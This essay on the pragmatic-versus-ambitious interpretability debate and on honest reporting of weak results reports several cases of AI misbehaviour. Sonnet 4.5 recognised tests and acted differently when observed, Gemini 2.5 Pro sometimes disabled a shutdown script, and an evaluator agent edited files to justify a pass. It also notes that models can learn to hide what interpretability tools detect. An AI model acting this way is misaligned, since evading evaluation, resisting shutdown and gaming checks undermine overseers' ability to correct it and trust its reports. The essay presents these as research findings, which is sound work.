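In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. This made it a public argument whether a field should keep developing methods that beat their rivals but fail their tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the next day, Neel Nanda explained the change largely through the team's experience with SAEs. The team had spent the first half of 2024 improving the SAEs' reconstruction scores, and Nanda didn't think he had learned much from it. The team learned more once it asked what SAEs could be used for, and found that they are better at discovery than at tasks where the concept is already known.

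The team now begins with a goal for future systems, such as stopping models from believing they are being tested. It then picks a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including ones that never look inside the model. They may also explore without a task in mind, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether anything they have found holds up on a proxy task.

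Nanda's favourite example comes from Anthropic. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, because it had learned to recognise tests. The researchers recorded its activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Nanda says that years of ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing to this result. However, if that difference also represents some other concept, subtracting it could cause misbehaviour that the model would never show by itself. DeepMind's researchers doubt that this happened, but a better understanding of what the difference represents would answer the question.

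One DeepMind investigation needed no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions were confusing it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

One objection to the pragmatic approach is that proxies drift away from the goal. A lie detector that catches only models that say in their written reasoning that they are lying could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every careful liar. The DeepMind team gives this kind of example and advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxies. That is good advice, but it doesn't tell them how to notice that a proxy has stopped tracking a goal which, by assumption, they can't yet measure. The stand-alone tests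 in AuditBench were proxies of this kind. They failed to predict what helped the agent, and the team could discover this only because it also had the resources to run the agent.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, objects that pragmatic interpretability judges work by two standards, understanding a model and improving a metric, and that the metric soon takes over. Studying a model's internals takes more resources than using black-box methods but has to compete with them, so methods survive by winning that comparison, whether or not they teach anyone anything. The post gives the NLA as an example that may fail by both standards, citing the NLA paper's acknowledgment that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description. The worry about incentives is fair, but a proxy task can also test understanding, for example by requiring a prediction of what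 a particular intervention will do. DeepMind asks for comparisons with simple baselines mainly when the contribution is a method, and it is hard to show that a method is useful without them.

An older objection is that early science looks useless. In a 2023 comment on Charbel-Raphaël's critique of the field, Richard Ngo argued that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand, just as they could hardly have imagined the uses of electricity before they knew what it was. Critics of DeepMind's announcement made much the same argument, citing Newton and Darwin. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) had made a more specific version of it by defending work on superposition as a foundation for later goals. The examples from history are accurate but selective, because work that looked useless and turned out to be useless is mostly forgotten. DeepMind's team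 agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and claims only that too many already do.

Leo Gao published the main defence of the ambitious programme, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), within days. He compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects real understanding to hold up better than a fix that works for unknown reasons when the way AI systems work changes.

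Gao, who led the work on the GPT-4 autoencoder, writes that the strongest metrics researchers can devise give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", so people use weaker ones. He sees this as a healthy sign, because it leaves plenty of room to measure progress by moving to stricter tests. But a result that passes a stricter test looks no more impressive than an older result that passed an easier one, so nobody wants to write it up. He thinks the field has to start rewarding rigour.

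Gao bases his claim of progress on a comparison of circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a somewhat stricter test. However, the team did this in new models it had trained to be sparse, and Gao can only guess that the technique will extend to existing ones. In Laudan's terms, this is a high rate of progress from a low starting point, on problems the researchers chose.

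A commenter on Gao's post questioned whether the goal is coherent, arguing that to answer one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to account for the whole model to show that nothing hidden elsewhere invalidates the answer. If good but incomplete arguments are enough, the commenter saw little difference between the ambitious programme and the pragmatic one. Another commenter saw a difference when developers train a model against the signal from an interpretability tool. This training rewards the model for hiding what the tool detects, and a deeper understanding might hold up longer. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, also from December 2025, takes a position in between and agrees with the pragmatists that research needs grounding in real behaviour and data.

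The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither claims that today's methods can show a model to be free of deception. Nanda regards that aim as a narrow way to think about interpretability's value, and every method scores zero on Gao's strictest metrics. Both camps are willing to use partial results as leads. They disagree about which methods deserve more years of work, and the measured scores can't settle much of that disagreement because one camp doubts the scores and the other expects them to be low for now.

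If the scores don't settle the question, the quality of the explanations might. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory virtues framework (2025) draws criteria for judging explanations from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The Bayesian tradition values accuracy and simplicity, and Thomas Kuhn's list adds consistency, scope and fruitfulness. David Deutsch asks that an explanation be hard to vary, so that changing a detail would spoil it. The nomological tradition prefers explanations that appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they take many of these virtues into account. These proofs use an account of a network's mechanism to prove a bound on its performance. Explaining a neuron as responding to "words related to food" does badly by the same criteria, because the explanation would still fit after almost any change in what the neuron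 does.

These criteria can help researchers choose what to pursue, but they can't rule out a bad lot, in which every available explanation is wrong. Van Fraassen warned, about simplicity in particular, that people's successes all come from among the descriptions they are able to give. He compared this to a frog that notices small moving objects but hardly anything at rest. Its success in catching flies doesn't indicate how many animals are sitting still around it. Similarly, a simple and elegant circuit may be typical of a network, or only of the parts that current methods can detect.

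## How to report a weak result that leads its field

To apply the rule in the last section, a reader needs to know how many false leads a tool produces, what resources it takes to run and how the alternatives score. Papers often leave these figures out, which can mislead readers even when every number reported is correct.

### How honest numbers mislead

A ratio doesn't show how low both scores are. If one method finds 14 faults and its rival finds 3, the ratio is the same whether there were 100 faults to find or 1,000.

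A ranking without a null baseline doesn't show whether its top method does better than chance, because one method would rank first even if all the scores were random.

If a team tries fifty settings for its own method but runs the competing method on its defaults, part of the lead comes from the extra tuning rather than the method itself.

Successful examples are easy to find even for a poor method. A tool that succeeds 14% of the time produces about 14 case studies per 100 attempts, more than most papers have room for. A reader who sees only the best three can't tell the tool from one that succeeds 90% of the time.

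A team can also choose its metric after seeing the results. Suppose a team compares its method with an equally good one on ten unrelated metrics. Its method has a 99.9% chance of leading on at least one metric, and a 22% chance of leading on at least one by a margin that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Apparent progress in other fields

Document search has had shared tests since the 1990s. At the yearly TREC evaluations, teams run their search systems on the same documents and queries. The usual score is average precision, which for one query is

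$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k} P(k)\, r_k ,$$

where $R$ is the number of relevant documents, $P(k)$ is the share of the first $k$ results that are relevant, and $r_k$ is 1 if result $k$ is relevant and 0 if not. If a query has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, the score is (1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75.

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected scores published on TREC collections since 1998. Dozens of experiments showed improvements, often statistically significant, but there was little evidence that search had improved over the decade. Many baselines were worse than the median system from the original evaluations. A companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), drew on 108 publications. On one collection, the free search engine Terrier beat all but four of the results published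 since its release in 2005.

The individual gains may have been real. A typical paper adds one idea to a plain system and shows that the score rises. But if two ideas use the same clue, adding the second to a system that already has the first gains nothing. Many papers can therefore each improve on a plain system while the best system's score stays the same.

The habit persisted for another decade. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) analysed 109 papers with results on a TREC collection from 2004. A third of them used a baseline that scored below the median system of 2004. In 60%, even the best result was below that of RM3 with default settings. RM3 is a standard method that adds words from the top results to the query. The highest score among these papers dated from 2009.

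Yang and colleagues then added five neural ranking models to a tuned version of RM3, and only DRMM improved it significantly. In its original paper, DRMM had raised average precision by 0.024, from 0.255 to 0.279. When added to tuned RM3, it raised average precision by about half as much, 0.012 to 0.014, and reached up to 0.315.

By then, Google had released the language model BERT. *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval* (Yang, Zhang and Lin, 2019) applied it to one sentence at a time, combined the sentence scores, and reported the highest average precision of any neural method on its test collections. Jimmy Lin, whose 2018 essay had attacked the "neural hype", recanted a year later in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021). He had still been right that weak baselines made it hard to tell whether neural methods worked, but those baselines were not evidence that such methods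 never would.

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have a similar history. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 papers on deep-learning recommenders from four leading conferences and could reproduce the results of seven. Six of the seven often lost to simple methods that the team had tuned, such as suggesting items similar to ones the user already liked. The seventh beat the simple methods but not always a well-tuned linear model. Its advantage was solid on one metric but very small on another.

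On one dataset, a single list of the most popular items, shown to every user, had the right item in its top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. The list is a null baseline for personal recommendation because it uses no information about the user, but the paper introducing the neural method did not include this comparison. Another neural method had beaten every simple one by a wide margin on its developers' own split of a dataset into training and test data. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, as the original paper described, the method did no better than the popularity list.

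Weak baselines spread because papers mostly compare new neural methods with older neural ones. One method from 2017 became a standard comparison in later papers, although simple methods beat it on one of its two datasets and a linear model beat it on the other. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), also found that simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 neural methods that the team could reproduce.

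The most recent of these cases concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. Solving them numerically is slow, so researchers train neural networks to do it faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method and found that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. Some compared the network with an inefficient solver. Others compared it with a solver set to a much higher accuracy than the network could reach, which overstates the network's advantage because the same solver can run orders of magnitude faster at lower accuracy.

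McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the baseline won seven of them. One network that was supposed to be up to 1,000 times faster was ten times slower than the baseline. Another with the same claimed speedup was seven times faster, which is still useful.

McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 papers on a technique that its users know to be slower than standard solvers. Only 8% of these papers gave the speed comparison in the abstract, and only 12% gave it anywhere. Of the 76 papers that claimed to be faster, 80% put the comparison in the abstract. Researchers make many choices about what to test and emphasise, and the choices they make after seeing the results tend to favour positive findings. McGreivy and Hakim don't accuse anyone of fraud.

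All three fields could check results against something close to an answer key: relevant documents, users' actual choices and accurate solutions. Interpretability usually has no answer key, so weak baselines may be even harder to notice there.

### What to report

A useful report of a weak result that leads its field would include eight things.

1. **The absolute score, with counts and an interval.** Readers can calculate a ratio from two scores but can't recover the scores from a ratio. The interval should reflect every source of chance, including the choice of target models and the random draws that make scores for GPT-2's neurons and for SAE features so unstable.
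2. **A null baseline.** It should go through the same pipeline as the method. For a learned method, this can be a copy with its learned parts frozen at random values, if the report makes clear what the copy can still learn.
3. **The best simple rival, with equal tuning.** The report should give the number of settings tried for each method. McGreivy and Hakim also want a paragraph on why the baseline is a strong one, and an open admission if the researchers aren't sure.
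4. **The ceiling, or a statement that nobody knows it.** A score of 14% means one thing if an expert gets 60% and another if an expert gets 16%.
5. **The cost.** This includes computing time, the work of checking false leads and any training the method needs first. Speed comparisons for fluid equations usually leave out the cost of generating data and training the network.
6. **How the researchers chose their examples.** A random sample shows what a user can expect. Hand-picked examples can show what a success looks like, provided that the report gives the success rate next to them.
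7. **The conditions in which the lead disappears.** A user's situation may be one of them. An auditor who can search the pretraining data, for instance, gains nothing from a natural language autoencoder in the auditing game.
8. **A use for which the score would be enough.** The researchers know the method's failures best, and without this statement readers will supply a use of their own.

### Two summaries of one tool

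The first section's invented tool named the planted fault in 14 of 100 copies of a model. The best rival got 3, guessing would get 1, and an expert got 60. Suppose we also learn that the team ran the rival on its default settings, and that with equal tuning it finds 6. On the faulty copies, the new tool named a wrong fault 30 times and reported nothing 56 times. It also reported a fault in 30 of 100 sound copies. A run takes eight hours of computing time, compared with ten minutes for the rival. A rare word triggered 40 of the faults, and of these the new tool found 12 and the tuned rival 3. Of the other 60, the new tool found 2 and the tuned rival 3.

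Here is a misleading summary with no false statement in it:

> The new tool finds hidden faults nearly five times as often as the best existing tool does on its standard settings, which sets a new state of the art. It names the exact fault in three case studies, including one the existing tool missed. The results are a promising step towards reliable audits.

A fair summary might read:

> The new tool named the planted fault in 14 of 100 copies of one model (95% interval 8.5–22%). Guessing would find 1, and an expert with the training records found 60. The best rival found 3 on its default settings and 6 when tuned as much as the new tool, which therefore leads by 8 points (interval about 0 to 17). The whole lead came from faults with a rare trigger word, a pattern the team noticed afterwards. The new tool also reported faults in 30 of 100 sound copies. It needs eight hours per model, while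 the rival needs ten minutes. In ten cases chosen at random, it succeeded once. It may suggest leads when they are easy to check, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a model is sound.

The revision reports a lead of 8 points instead of "nearly five times" because tuning doubled the rival's score. The interval for the lead now includes zero, so the lead is in doubt. The tool scores above guessing, so it finds something, and the expert's score shows that most of the faults could be found. The random sample replaces three successes that any tool with this score could have produced.

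An auditor can use the rare trigger words to judge when the tool is worth trying. But the team found this pattern by looking through the results, so it needs a new test, and a fair summary includes when they noticed it.

The figures on sound copies support the last sentence. If half of all models have a fault, only 14 of every 74 reported faults are real, or about one in five. A clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 50% to 56 / (56 + 70), or 44%. Calling the method "a promising step towards reliable audits" would suggest a use that these numbers rule out.

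If an abstract's word limit leaves room for only one sentence, a fair summary could be "The tool found 14 of 100 planted faults, compared with 6 for a tuned rival and 60 for an expert."

### Stricter practice in interpretability

Several proposals from 2026 would have others check such claims. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reads an interpretability project's report, runs its code and tries its findings on new models or data. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion the evidence didn't support.

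In one project, the report claimed strong support for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, removing the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts, but the report drew the wrong conclusion from this null baseline. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it was calculated on the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72, so the undisclosed choice had made the result look slightly worse.

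The 90% is not an estimate for published papers, because AI agents produced most of the projects and some failures were as small as a missing software package. A project also failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. The evaluator caught 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found and reported 51 more. Its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45% when it could not run code. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. Bai and colleagues warn that yes-or-no checklists handle mixed evidence badly.

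Rerunning a paper's code is no substitute for comparing its method with a strong baseline, because the rerun reproduces any weak baseline too. The seven recommender systems that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues first tested were all reproducible, yet simple methods still often beat six of them.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) proposes three standards for interpretability claims. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning the same mechanism turns up in repeated runs and on unfamiliar data. It should also be predictive, meaning it implies what the model will do in new conditions.

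They illustrate this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form. Suppose one neuron controls that choice, and every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit the data, but they predict different behaviour for a female doctor.

The paper rates four families of methods against the three standards, and none meets them all. Probing comes closest, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two, while SAEs get a "no" for reproducibility and two "maybes". These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and falsifiability depends more on the claim than on the method. A researcher could use the same SAE to make a vague claim or to predict the result of a particular intervention. The standards also don't require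 comparing a claim with any alternative, so a claim could meet all three and still predict less than a person could from the transcript alone.

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting on five dimensions: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable it is, whether the parts it names are causally responsible, and whether people can use it. Researchers should report all five, not only the favourable ones. For stability, one of the suggested measures is

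$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\max_\omega m(\omega) - \min_\omega m(\omega)}{\text{mean}_\omega \, m(\omega)},$$

where $m(\omega)$ is the result with settings $\omega$. If the invented tool found 14, 9 and 4 faults with three reasonable settings, its sensitivity would be 10/9, or 1.1. A reader would then know that 14 was the best of a wide range.

### When the standard is too harsh

Strict standards can also do harm. Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues argued that even a significant gain over a poor baseline should not by itself merit publication. They admitted that if results were easy to compare with past ones, many papers would be "at risk of summary rejection". Of the 109 search papers in the 2019 analysis, only six beat the best system of 2004. If journals had required papers to beat that system, they would have rejected DRMM, even though it improved on a strong baseline.

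The same would happen in interpretability if reviewers judged every method by what a safety claim requires. A tool too weak to certify a model can still be worth a paper, so reviewers can ask instead whether the comparison was fair and the report complete. McGreivy and Hakim similarly think reviewers should not reject a paper for failing to beat a baseline, but may reject one for comparing against it unfairly.

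Publishing only the winners would also distort the record. Suppose 20 teams each build a tool with the same true success rate as the rival, 3%, and test it on 100 models. There is an 81% chance that at least one team finds six or more faults and can claim to have doubled the rival's rate. If the other teams can't publish, readers will see an apparent advance without the results that would make them doubt it.

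McGreivy and Hakim suggest registered reports as a remedy. Reviewers judge the question and the plan before anyone runs the experiment, and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. This format suits a planned comparison, such as an auditing benchmark, better than open-ended exploration, where researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for.

The reporting list could itself become a barrier. Barez and colleagues concede that evaluating all five of their dimensions may require too many resources for large studies. A small team may be unable to pay for an expert ceiling or a hundred sound models, but it can still state which figures are missing. Negative results need the same care as positive ones, because a team that tunes the baselines but neglects the new method can make a good idea look worthless.
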